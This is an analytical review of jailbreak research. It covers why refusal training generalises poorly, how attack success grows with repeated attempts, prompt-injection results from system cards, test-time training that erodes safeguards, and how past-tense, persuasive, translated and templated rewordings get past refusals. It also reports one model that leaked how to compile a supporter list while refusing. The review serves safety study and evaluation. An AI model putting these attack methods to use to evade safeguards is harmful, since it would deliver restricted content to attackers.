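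Comparing training sets of different sizes gives better evidence about what the model learned. Compared with a smaller set of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests, the larger set cut the ASR on plain requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, but the ASR on JailbreakChat templates rose from 31.5% to 45.5%. The improvement on plain requests therefore didn't carry over to the templates. The rise itself may have another cause, because the number of helpful examples grew twelvefold and the number of refusals only sixfold, which made refusals a smaller share of the training data.

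A 70-billion-parameter version did worse than the small one on JailbreakChat templates (70%) and the cipher role-play (94.5% against 58%), but better on past-tense and persuasive prompts. Greater size made the model more vulnerable to some attacks, as Wei and colleagues had warned.

### Looking for shortcuts inside the model

Wang and colleagues explain the failure with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and work on another. In informal terms:

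ε_test ≤ ε_train + d(p_train, p_test) + λ

The error on test prompts, ε_test, is at most ε_train + d + λ, where ε_train is the error on training prompts, d is the distance between the model's internal representations of training and test prompts, and λ is an error that this kind of model can't avoid. Training on more plain requests can reduce ε_train but may leave d large. For the soup chatbot, d would be large if the ship's-cook scene and the innkeeper's letter produced very different activations, even though both are requests for the same recipe.

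To look at this distance, they reduced the model's activations to two dimensions and plotted them. Plain harmful requests were clearly separate from ordinary requests, but disguised ones were mixed in with the ordinary requests. They made the same plot for two models that other researchers had trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) and representation rerouting (RR), methods that act directly on the activations. In those models, all the attacks were separate from ordinary requests.

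The comparison is not quite fair, because the LAT and RR models started from a chat version of Llama 3 that already resisted 98% of the JailbreakChat attacks. The plots also don't show which feature the refusal-trained model uses instead of intent. They are consistent with the paper's explanation, "superficial shortcuts", but don't demonstrate it.

### Safety Reasoning with Guidelines

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), changes the answers in the training set. GPT-4o receives each harmful request with guidelines to reason in steps, reflect on its reasoning, score its safety from 0 to 1 and base the final answer on the score. One model then checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and another checks that the answer is a refusal. The team discards examples that fail either check and removes the guidelines from the rest, so the trained model learns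 to reason this way without being told to.

With T for the reasoning and y for the final answer, the loss on one example, in its usual form, becomes:

−log p_θ(T, y | x) = −log p_θ(T | x) − log p_θ(y | x, T)

The cook rule could predict a stock refusal but not a discussion of why someone might want the leek soup recipe. The model can lower the first term on the right only by using more of the request. Shortcuts are still possible, because reasoning can also become formulaic.

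The ASR on the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent, was:

| Attack | Refusal training | Refusal training, best of 64 | SRG | SRG, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| JailbreakChat template | 45.5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Cipher role-play | 58 | 16.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Past tense | 50 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 32 | 44 | 4 |

SRG cut the greedy ASR by an average of 45 percentage points across the four disguised attacks, and by 54 on the larger model. Jailbreaks also became much less effective on Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2 models. Both kinds of training used the same harmful requests, so the gain must come from the new answers. Because GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, training on it may have taught the model something new rather than bringing out knowledge it already had.

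With the smaller training set, models trained only to reason in steps failed on 30% of JailbreakChat attacks, only slightly below the 31.5% for refusal training. Adding reflection and safety scores reduced the failure rate to 11%, and making the final answer depend on the score reduced it to 4.5%. Without this dependence, one model gave its own draft a safety score of 0.0 and still produced a harmful answer.

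SRG was much weaker against PAIR, a method in which another language model keeps revising the attack. PAIR's success rate on the smaller model fell only from 96% to 68%. Most of the successful attacks used invented roles or scenarios, so the researchers added an instruction to stay careful in virtual situations. This lowered the rate to 14% but made no difference to the refusal-trained model. SRG therefore made the model easier to patch, but the researchers wrote the patch for a tactic they had just seen succeed.

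On the chat version of Llama 3, SRG also did worse than the two methods that act on activations, letting through 26% of persuasive attacks, against 2% for LAT and 4% for RR. Average scores in coding, mathematics and tool use were slightly higher with SRG than with refusal training. None of those tests measures over-refusal, so refusing the pot-scrubbing scene would not lower a model's scores.

### A flaw in shared representations

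Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that safety training is only part of the problem. They studied transfer, where a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They gave 20 open models the same 10,329 attacks, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, and sampled ten answers to each.

They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model and measured how much the two lists overlapped. An attack's strength on one model best predicted its success on another when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair had low transfer by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs had high transfer.

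They then made some models more similar by training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, together with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more effective on the teacher, though the student's training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

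Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed partly because of "a more fundamental flaw in contextual representations", the activations a model computes for a prompt. If they are right, better refusal data may not be enough. They recommend classifiers outside the model. A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, makes a narrower claim about why attacks transfer between models. It adds that persona-style attacks transfer far more often than ciphers, which seem to depend on quirks of particular models.

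Transfer alone is weak evidence of a shared internal flaw. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove that two networks that give the same output for every input are vulnerable to the same input attacks, even if their internal representations differ. Training a student on a teacher's answers makes both its behavior and its representations of prompts more like the teacher's, so the experiment doesn't show which change increased the transfer.

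Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that a direction in a model's activations, taken from one class of jailbreak, could be used to make quite different classes less effective. This suggests that the classes share a mechanism, but that mechanism could be either a flaw in how the model represents prompts or a narrow trigger for refusal that all the attacks avoid.

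### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The two accounts overlap, since Wang and colleagues also describe the failure in terms of representations, but they differ on how much of it comes from the safety training. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same pretrained model on different refusal sets, one with attacks featuring ship's cooks and another with attacks featuring innkeepers. Different attacks should succeed on each copy if shortcuts cause the failure, while mostly the same attacks should succeed on all of them if the pretrained representations do.

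The SRG results come close to this test, because only the answers in the training set changed. The attack success rate on JailbreakChat templates fell from 45.5% to 4%, which favours the shortcut account for those templates but isn't decisive, because fine-tuning also changes a model's representations and could have repaired a flaw from pretraining.

Wang and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, using one refusal set to train several pretrained models: Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2. After ordinary refusal training, between 49.5% and 66.5% of JailbreakChat attacks succeeded. These rates don't show whether the same prompts succeeded on each model. It would support the shared-representation account if the successful prompts overlapped most between models that were already similar before safety training.

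Researchers can also check whether a jailbroken model still recognises the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) measured separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. With some jailbreaks, the refusal signal dropped but the model still represented the request as harmful, so the failure came after it had understood the request. Refusal training may have been too narrow, or another objective may have outweighed it. Persuasive prompts, by contrast, sometimes made the model represent a harmful request as harmless, which is consistent with a flaw in its representations. *HARC* (2026) found that the two signals diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this by suppressing refusal whether or not the model recognises harm.

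Both accounts may therefore be right about different attacks. Persuasion was also the hardest of the four disguised attacks for SRG to stop, which would make sense if the model misread the request before it began to reason. Artificially strengthening the harm signal while the model reads a persuasive prompt would test this more directly. If the model then refused, the link from recognising harm to refusing would be intact, and the fault would lie in how the model represented the request.

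## The same template used again and again

Even when a model recognises a request as harmful, it refuses only with some probability. The chatbot may refuse a customer's ship's-cook scene on Monday, then give the leek soup recipe when the customer pastes in the same scene on Tuesday. It may have generated different words by chance, the restaurant chain may have changed the model's weights, or the earlier part of the conversation may have been different.

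### Why one refusal does not settle the next

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a chatbot normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the chatbot always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. At ordinary settings, a model that starts with "I'm sorry" 99 times in 100 will occasionally start with "Soften the leeks", and the rest of the answer tends to follow from its opening.

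Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimated this hidden probability for four small open models. Under greedy decoding, none gave a harmful answer to any of 100 plain harmful requests. For each request, the researchers followed up to two of the most likely tokens at each of the first eight steps. A language model judged which of the resulting openings were harmful, and the researchers added up the probabilities of those openings. The total was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B, so models with the same score under greedy decoding differed by up to about a hundredfold.

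Eight tokens are too few to hold a full answer, so 0.211 is not an attack success rate. The estimates do help rank combinations of a request and a template by how often they succeed. When the researchers sampled 100 longer answers to each of 540 combinations, the rank correlations between the estimates and the success rates were between 0.53 and 0.73.

### From one attempt to many

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds the rest of the time:

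ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, the chance that all 100 attempts are refused is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so ASR@100 is about 63%. A tester who tries the ship's-cook scene once will almost certainly see a refusal, even though a customer who pastes it in 100 times will probably get the recipe.

This calculation uses the same p for every request. Suppose instead that the model never reveals half of the chain's recipes (p = 0) and reveals each of the others in 2% of attempts. The mean is still 1%. After 100 attempts at each recipe, the customer has about 87% of the second half (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) and none of the first, so ASR@100 is about 43%. If the model always reveals one recipe in a hundred and never reveals the others, the mean is again 1%, but attempts after the first don't raise the ASR.

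| Attempts per recipe | Every recipe at 1% | Half at 0%, half at 2% | One in 100 at 100%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 1% |

With n requests that have different chances pᵢ, the formula becomes an average:

ASR@k = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

For a given mean, any spread in pᵢ lowers ASR@k once k is above 1. The attack succeeds on the easy requests early and later attempts fall on the hard ones, so the curve flattens. A tester who knows only the single-attempt ASR therefore can't calculate the rest of the curve. A flat curve also doesn't help a chain if its most valuable recipe is the one that the attack extracts every time.

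### Models of repeated sampling

Researchers have tried to predict the whole curve from a small test. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, studied an attack that sends many slightly and randomly altered copies of a harmful request. He gives each request a barrier E, so that one attempt succeeds with probability of roughly e^(−E), and finds that the barriers approximately follow a bell curve across requests. The success rate after k attempts is then roughly:

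ASR@k ≈ 1 − average of exp(−k·e^(−E))

The average is taken over requests that differ in difficulty. On Qwen2.5 3B, the typical barrier was 3.07, with a standard deviation of 0.55. For a request one standard deviation harder than typical, an attack would succeed 2.7% of the time per attempt and about 93% of the time within 100 attempts. On the 7B version, the barriers were higher and more spread out (4.40 and 1.76), and an attack on the corresponding request would succeed within 100 attempts only about 19% of the time. The barriers depend partly on the test setup, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations for each model.

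Earlier studies fitted a power law, which assumes that each doubling of the attempts cuts the share of requests still unbroken by the same factor. In Biroli's data, each doubling cuts the share by more as the attempts add up. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts, where doubling cuts the share by 7%, to more than 2 at several hundred, where doubling cuts it by over 75%. A power law fitted to a short test would therefore make a model look safer against a persistent attacker than it is. Biroli's own statistical model, fitted to at most 100 alterations per request, predicted the share still unbroken at up to 10,000 alterations to within a factor of about 1.2. The best earlier method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

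He also explains why some researchers saw the curve steepen abruptly at the end. A test set has a limited number of requests, 400 in his case. Once the attack has succeeded on all but the hardest one, the curve follows that request's own (1 − p)ᵏ.

For the first several attempts, sampling another answer to the same altered copy of a prompt worked about as well as making a new copy. After that, resampling brought diminishing returns, because each wording has its own chance of success and repeating it doesn't improve that chance.

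The study covers open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and doesn't model attackers who revise their prompts after reading the replies. The absolute rates are also unreliable. One automated judge flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful and another flagged 0.3%. Human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Biroli's curve extrapolated well with either judge.

### Published results by number of attempts

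Developers report safety tests in system cards, which accompany new models. Some cards now give prompt-injection results for several values of k, the number of attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success on every target, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates rose more slowly, as they would if some targets were easier to attack than others.

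Two later cards use a newer Gray Swan benchmark of planted instructions, drawn from public contests. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, where the model controls a computer through its screen. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked on several models.

| Model | Attacks in the test set | After 1 attempt | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 (July 2026) | 0.2% | 2.0% |
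| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 (July 2026) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 (September 2026) | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,804 (September 2026) | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 1.0% |

All the models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting. In the July tests, reported in its card for Opus 5, Anthropic ran the Claude models without additional safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol ran through OpenAI's public service, which may include some. In the September tests, reported in the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic left out safeguards specific to prompt injection but kept general classifiers that can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both the attacks and the set-up had changed by September, so the higher figures for Opus 5 don't show that it had become weaker.

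Fifteen attempts in this benchmark are probably fifteen different attacks on the same scenario, since the pool holds about 49 attacks per scenario. So the figures measure the effect of trying different attacks more than the effect of repeating one.

Anthropic also reports tests with 200 attempts per scenario, using an attack program called Shade. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against new ones. In the July computer-use test, 0.54% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. All 15 successful attempts were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine of them would have had at least one successful attempt. In the coding test, the overall rate was almost the same, 0.56%, but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios.

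The success of injection attacks depends on both the type of task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In an article on the Claude Opus 4.8 card, VentureBeat notes that other developers' cards do not separate injection results by type of environment.

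Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts, and warns that this gives "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. The assistant could also still be vulnerable to attackers of the same kind. If attempts are independent, 6,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, and at that rate another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

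### Template collections from 2022 and 2023

Little direct evidence shows how current frontier models handle the old public collections. Promptfoo supplies its 67 templates as a tool, without scores for particular models. By default it applies only one template to each test request, so a model may pass on the basis of a single answer per request. Developers have little reason to publish scores on tests that their models nearly always pass. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier injection benchmark for this reason, after its models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

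Older and smaller models do poorly when testers repeat the templates. Kapoor and colleagues tested 30 harmful requests with a library of 18 templates, including DAN and similar personas. With 100 answers per template, or 1,800 attempts per request, three of their four models gave at least one harmful answer to every request, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did so for 77% of them. These models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier model with newer safety training and separate filters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the best models now resist public techniques much better. However, a template that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would not have counted as universal.

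### When the weights change

So far p has stayed fixed, but further training can change it. Companies often fine-tune a model on their own data, such as a restaurant chain's past conversations with customers. That training rewards the answers in the new data. If the data contains no refusals, nothing in the objective preserves them, so even harmless data can weaken them. Changes that help the model answer customers may also make it more willing to give out recipes it would previously have refused to give.

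Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, cite earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning can quickly remove safety training. They asked whether the much smaller updates made in test-time training have the same effect. This technique adjusts a model's weights for a few steps before the model answers a particular request, then discards the changes. Researchers developed it to improve performance on difficult tasks.

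The experiment used 50 harmful requests, with ten answers sampled for each. When the models adapted only to the text of the request, with no harmful answer to imitate, the average ASR@10 rose from 4% to 17%. Llama 3 8B went from 2% to 24% after two steps. But the effect was inconsistent. Gemma 7B rose from 10% to 18% after one step but fell to 6% after two, and Qwen3 32B never rose above its initial 2%. With only 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

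The results were far clearer when an attacker controlled the training examples. Training on a handful of examples in which the model started to comply with other harmful requests raised the average ASR@10 to 95%. On Llama 3 8B, the researchers also tried a known jailbreak template. Before the update, it failed in all ten attempts at each of 50 requests, but after five training steps it succeeded on nearly all of them. The template added little, because plain requests became about as effective.

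Such updates can also damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, which automated judges sometimes mark as harmful. Counting invalid answers as safe lowered the measured attack success rate by up to 13 percentage points. As a partial defence, the researchers suggest that providers keep a private set of harmful answers and check whether an update makes the model more likely to produce them. They expect attackers to find ways around this check.

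A user's requests can also reach different weights without any further training. In the September coding test with Shade, Fable 5.1's classifiers passed 95% of the answered requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The comparison is not entirely fair to Opus 4.8, since the classifiers chose which requests it received. But it shows that the same attack can fail against a product on one attempt and succeed on the next because a different model answered.

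### When the conversation changes

A model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so earlier messages are part of its input. Ten attempts in ten new conversations are ten draws with the same odds. Ten attempts in one conversation are not, because each follows a different history. If pᵢ is now the chance of success on attempt i, given that the earlier ones failed, then:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

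Suppose the first attack on the soup chatbot has a 1% chance of success, and the chance rises by one percentage point with each further attempt. The ASR@10 is then 43%, compared with 10% if the chance had stayed at 1%. The conversation history could also help the defence, because a string of refusals may make another refusal the most natural continuation, and an openly hostile conversation may reveal what the customer wants.

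The September card includes a small comparison between single requests and longer conversations about interfering with elections. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single harmful requests. In longer conversations it responded appropriately 90% of the time, with a margin of error of five percentage points. Opus 5 scored 100% and 91%. The two tests use different conversations and standards, so length alone may not explain the drop.

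In one of the conversations, a user repeatedly used invented identities to reframe a request for a list of political supporters. The model declined each time, but it weakened its refusals by describing how someone could put such a list together.

Repeating a request in separate conversations doesn't change a model's weights, so it doesn't weaken the model's resistance the way repeated warnings can make a person less attentive. Products that store notes on a user between conversations are a partial exception, because those notes become part of the context.

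### Telling the causes apart

A tester can separate luck from the other causes by changing one thing at a time. To estimate p, the tester can send the ship's-cook scene to one version of the model 100 times, each time in a new conversation. The tester can repeat this after an update to see the effect of new weights, or put the scene at the end of longer conversations to see the effect of context. The tester also needs to record which model produced each answer, in case a classifier passed the request to a different one.

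A small difference in success rate is weak evidence that an update changed anything. Suppose the scene fails all 100 times before an update and succeeds three times in 100 afterwards. If the update had no effect, three successes among the 200 attempts would all fall in the second hundred about 12% of the time. Ten successes would be much stronger evidence, because all ten would fall there by chance less than once in a thousand.

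## New wordings of known attacks

A customer who gets nowhere by resending the ship's-cook scene can reword it. Safety training can't include every way of asking for leek soup, so the developer depends on the model also refusing wordings that weren't in the training data. The evidence doesn't show refusals becoming steadily less likely as the wording moves further from the original. On some models, changing the tense is far more effective at getting past refusals than translating the request into French.

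### Synonyms and word order

The lightest rewordings replace or rearrange words but keep the same request in the same language. Most of the evidence on word choice comes from *SORRY-Bench*, for which Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote 440 unsafe requests as plain commands, ten in each of 44 categories ranging from harassment to unqualified legal advice. They then rewrote every request in 20 ways, which gave 8,800 more prompts, and ran eight models on them. A small model that they had trained on people's verdicts judged whether each answer gave substantial help with the request.

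The first row below gives the share of plain commands that four of the models answered. The other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 30% | 16% | 35% | 67% |
| Technical terms | +19 | +15 | +10 | +16 |
| Misspellings | +5 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Slang | +12 | +3 | +9 | −11 |
| Question | +2 | −1 | −1 | −13 |
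| Role-play | +5 | +4 | +8 | +30 |
| Logical appeal | +60 | +52 | +43 | +13 |
| French | +2 | +5 | +8 | +7 |
| Tamil | +1 | +22 | +34 | −49 |
| Caesar cipher | +16 | −14 | −33 | −67 |

Changes of a few points could be due to chance, but technical terms raised the rate on all eight models by 8 to 19 points. A technical term isn't a perfect synonym, since it also suggests that a professional is asking.

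The closest test of word order is a switch from the active to the passive voice. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) made this switch in 100 harmful questions. Google's small Gemma 2 2B model answered 11 of them in the active voice and 10 in the passive. On a model the team trained themselves, with ten attempts per question, the passive raised the attack success rate from 38% to 49%.

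### The past-tense study of 2024

Changing the tense of a request keeps its topic and most of its words. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests from the public collection JailbreakBench as questions about the past. They generated 20 rewordings of each request, and the target model answered each one. The table below gives ASR@20 in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge except where Llama 3 is named.

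| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama 3 as judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 45 |
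| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |

Allowing twenty attempts explains only part of the rise in the success rate. A single past-tense rewording succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, compared with 1% for the direct request. Llama 3 8B resisted the attack best, but its system prompt told it to refuse unsafe requests, while the other models ran with their default system prompts.

The developers of R2D2, an open model, used adversarial training against GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request. That training did little against requests reworded as plain questions about the past. GPT-4o also resisted GCG much better than it resisted past-tense questions. With Llama 3 as the judge, ready-made GCG strings from another model, Vicuna, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 1% to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions succeeded on 47% and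 65% respectively. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that OpenAI may have patched the known attack, but the strings may instead have transferred badly from Vicuna to GPT-4o.

With GPT-4 as the judge, future-tense rewordings were less effective than past-tense ones on every model, most clearly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations that their experiment can't distinguish: harmful requests in refusal training may more often concern future or hypothetical events than past ones, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about plans.

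Rewording harmful requests in the past tense almost always worked for malware, fraud and economic harm. It worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because individual words make those requests easy to recognize as harmful.

The attack also worked on OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer. Their input filters blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

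### Adding past-tense examples to training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse the past-tense rewordings. They split the 100 requests in half and paired 394 past-tense rewordings of one half with a stock refusal. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs mixed with ordinary conversations, then tested it on past-tense versions of the other half. Every mix contained the same 394 refusal examples, with between about 920 and 19,300 ordinary conversations.

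| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense ASR@20 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were therefore enough to stop the attack on new requests, but the first mix to do so also made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. The 2% mix gave a better trade-off, with both a slightly lower ASR and slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests than Llama 3 8B, which had an ASR of 27% and refused 19% of harmless requests.

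The harmless test requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, which makes them a demanding test of over-refusal, but they were phrased as commands. A model that had learned to refuse questions about how people used to do things would score well against the attack, but it might also refuse harmless historical questions, such as how medieval monks made soup. The test did not measure how often that would happen.

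### Is it the past tense or the question?

The past-tense rewordings changed both the tense of the requests and their form, from commands to questions. Klerings and colleagues separated the two changes by having a Llama model write seven versions of each of the same 100 harmful requests, including questions in the present, past and future tenses and a conditional form ("if someone wanted to make the leek soup, what would they do?").

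They then fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions plus a small share of safety examples, all phrased as commands. With ten attempts per request, harmful commands never succeeded, but present-tense questions succeeded 38% of the time and past-tense questions 58%. So about two thirds of the past-tense effect came from phrasing the request as a question. Future-tense questions succeeded about as often as present-tense ones, at 40%, while the conditional reached 85%.

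The same weakness appeared in all 16 finished open models tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters and included 2025 releases such as Olmo 3, Gemma 3 and Apertus. The conditional was the most effective form on every model, and it raised ASR@10 by 15 points (Tulu 3 70B) to 71 points (Apertus 8B) compared with commands. Larger size did not reliably protect a model, since the gap was wider on the larger model in three of the eight families.

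The training data are a likely cause. In the three open collections that the team analysed, commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts at each stage. When the team reworded the safety examples into varied forms and trained again, the success rate of attacks in the conditional fell from 85% to 8%, and that of attacks in the past tense fell from 58% to 10%. But the success rate of harmful commands rose from 0% to 23%, perhaps because fewer of the safety examples were now commands. The models kept their general abilities, but the team did not report how often these models refused harmless requests.

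SORRY-Bench reports the opposite result for questions, which six of its eight models refused slightly more often than commands. The share of requests answered fell most for Mistral and OpenChat, which answered two thirds of the plain commands. Rewording can do little to weaken refusals in models whose refusal training is already so weak, and these models may answer a question in general terms without producing the text that the command asked for. The benchmark also judges success on a single answer, not the best of ten.

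Published results on past-tense rewording are hard to find for closed text models from 2025 and 2026. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that the rewording also gets recent image generators to produce unsafe pictures, although the success rates in its summary and its results differ. There is better evidence on recent closed models for persuasion, which changes a request more than rewording it in the past tense does.

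### Style, genre and persuasion

A change of style keeps the request but alters the apparent speaker or setting. In SORRY-Bench, slang and uncommon dialects made GPT-4o more compliant and had mixed effects on other models. Role-play had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo but raised Mistral 7B's compliance by 30 points. Researchers still use these variations, and *PsychoSafe* (2026) lists 19 of them in its refusal tests.

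Persuasive versions had by far the largest effect. They give the model a reason to help, such as a logical argument or an expert's endorsement. With a logical appeal, GPT-4o answered 90% of the requests, three times as many as with plain commands.

Later models differ widely in how well they resist persuasive rewordings. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, allowed up to 80 attempts per request and found that these rewordings succeeded on 41% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 11% for plain requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, they succeeded on only 3%, compared with 9% for plain requests. Luo and Han also tried DAN and two similar persona templates, with five attempts each. None succeeded on more than 1% of requests to either model, while plain requests succeeded on 7% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. They attribute this to safety training on fixed personas.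 GPT-4o had apparently learned to refuse the well-known templates but still complied with many requests that were persuasively reworded.

The newest figures, from *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), are success rates for single attempts. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judges called the answer harmful. Persuasive rewordings succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Static templates were the least successful kind of attack on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and were not tested on Fable 5.1. The three models did not face exactly the same set of attempts, so the higher rate on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 may not reflect a real difference in robustness.

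### Other languages

Translating a request replaces nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Whether this weakens refusal depends on how well the model knows the language and how well its safety training carries over to it. In SORRY-Bench's Tamil tests, Mistral 7B answered far fewer requests than in English because it struggled with the language. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 understood Tamil well enough to help, and refused much less often than in English. The share of requests GPT-4o answered differed from English by no more than four percentage points in any of the five languages tested. Translation into French or Chinese made little difference for most models.

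The effect of ciphers also depends on the model's ability. Ciphers lowered the compliance rate of most models because their answers were nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal. GPT-4o could read two of the four encodings, and it became more compliant when requests used those two.

Luo and Han found a similar divide between older and newer models. With up to 36 attempts, a translation attack succeeded on 95% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 88% to Llama 3, but on none to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests had success rates of 8% on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude Sonnet 4, so translation lowered the attacker's chances on both.

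Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that refusal generalises across languages but not tenses because a model represents the same idea similarly in English and French, while the past and present tenses need distinct representations. This explanation fits GPT-4o well but not Llama 3 70B, which answered 35% of the plain commands in English and 69% in Tamil. Shared representations may exist only between languages that were common in the pretraining data.

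### Templates rewritten around the payload

The rewordings described so far mostly change a bare request, but an attacker can also rewrite the template that carries it. In a fixed template, only the last line of the ship's-cook scene changes between a request for leek soup and one for beetroot soup. Kim and colleagues developed embedded templates, in which a language model works the request into the whole text. The cook might be rinsing leeks as the scene opens, and the boy might complain about their smell before asking for the recipe. The scene, its layout and the tactic stay recognisable.

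To measure how much variety this adds, the researchers combined each template with 22 different requests and compared the embeddings of the finished prompts. The embeddings were spread more than five times as widely for embedded templates as for fixed ones. A defence that matches text would therefore have to handle more varied prompts, but the researchers' measurement doesn't show how often models refuse them.

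Kim and colleagues compared the success of embedded templates with that of WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that language models wrote more freely. GPT-4o, which also wrote the embedded prompts and answered them, rated answers from 1 for full refusal to 4 for full compliance. The average was 2.40 for embedded templates and 2.29 for WildJailbreak, although WildJailbreak produced more answers with the top score. Kim and colleagues call this average an attack success rate, but it isn't the share of attacks that succeeded. They didn't compare the success of embedded and fixed templates, so the study doesn't show whether embedding makes an old template more effective.

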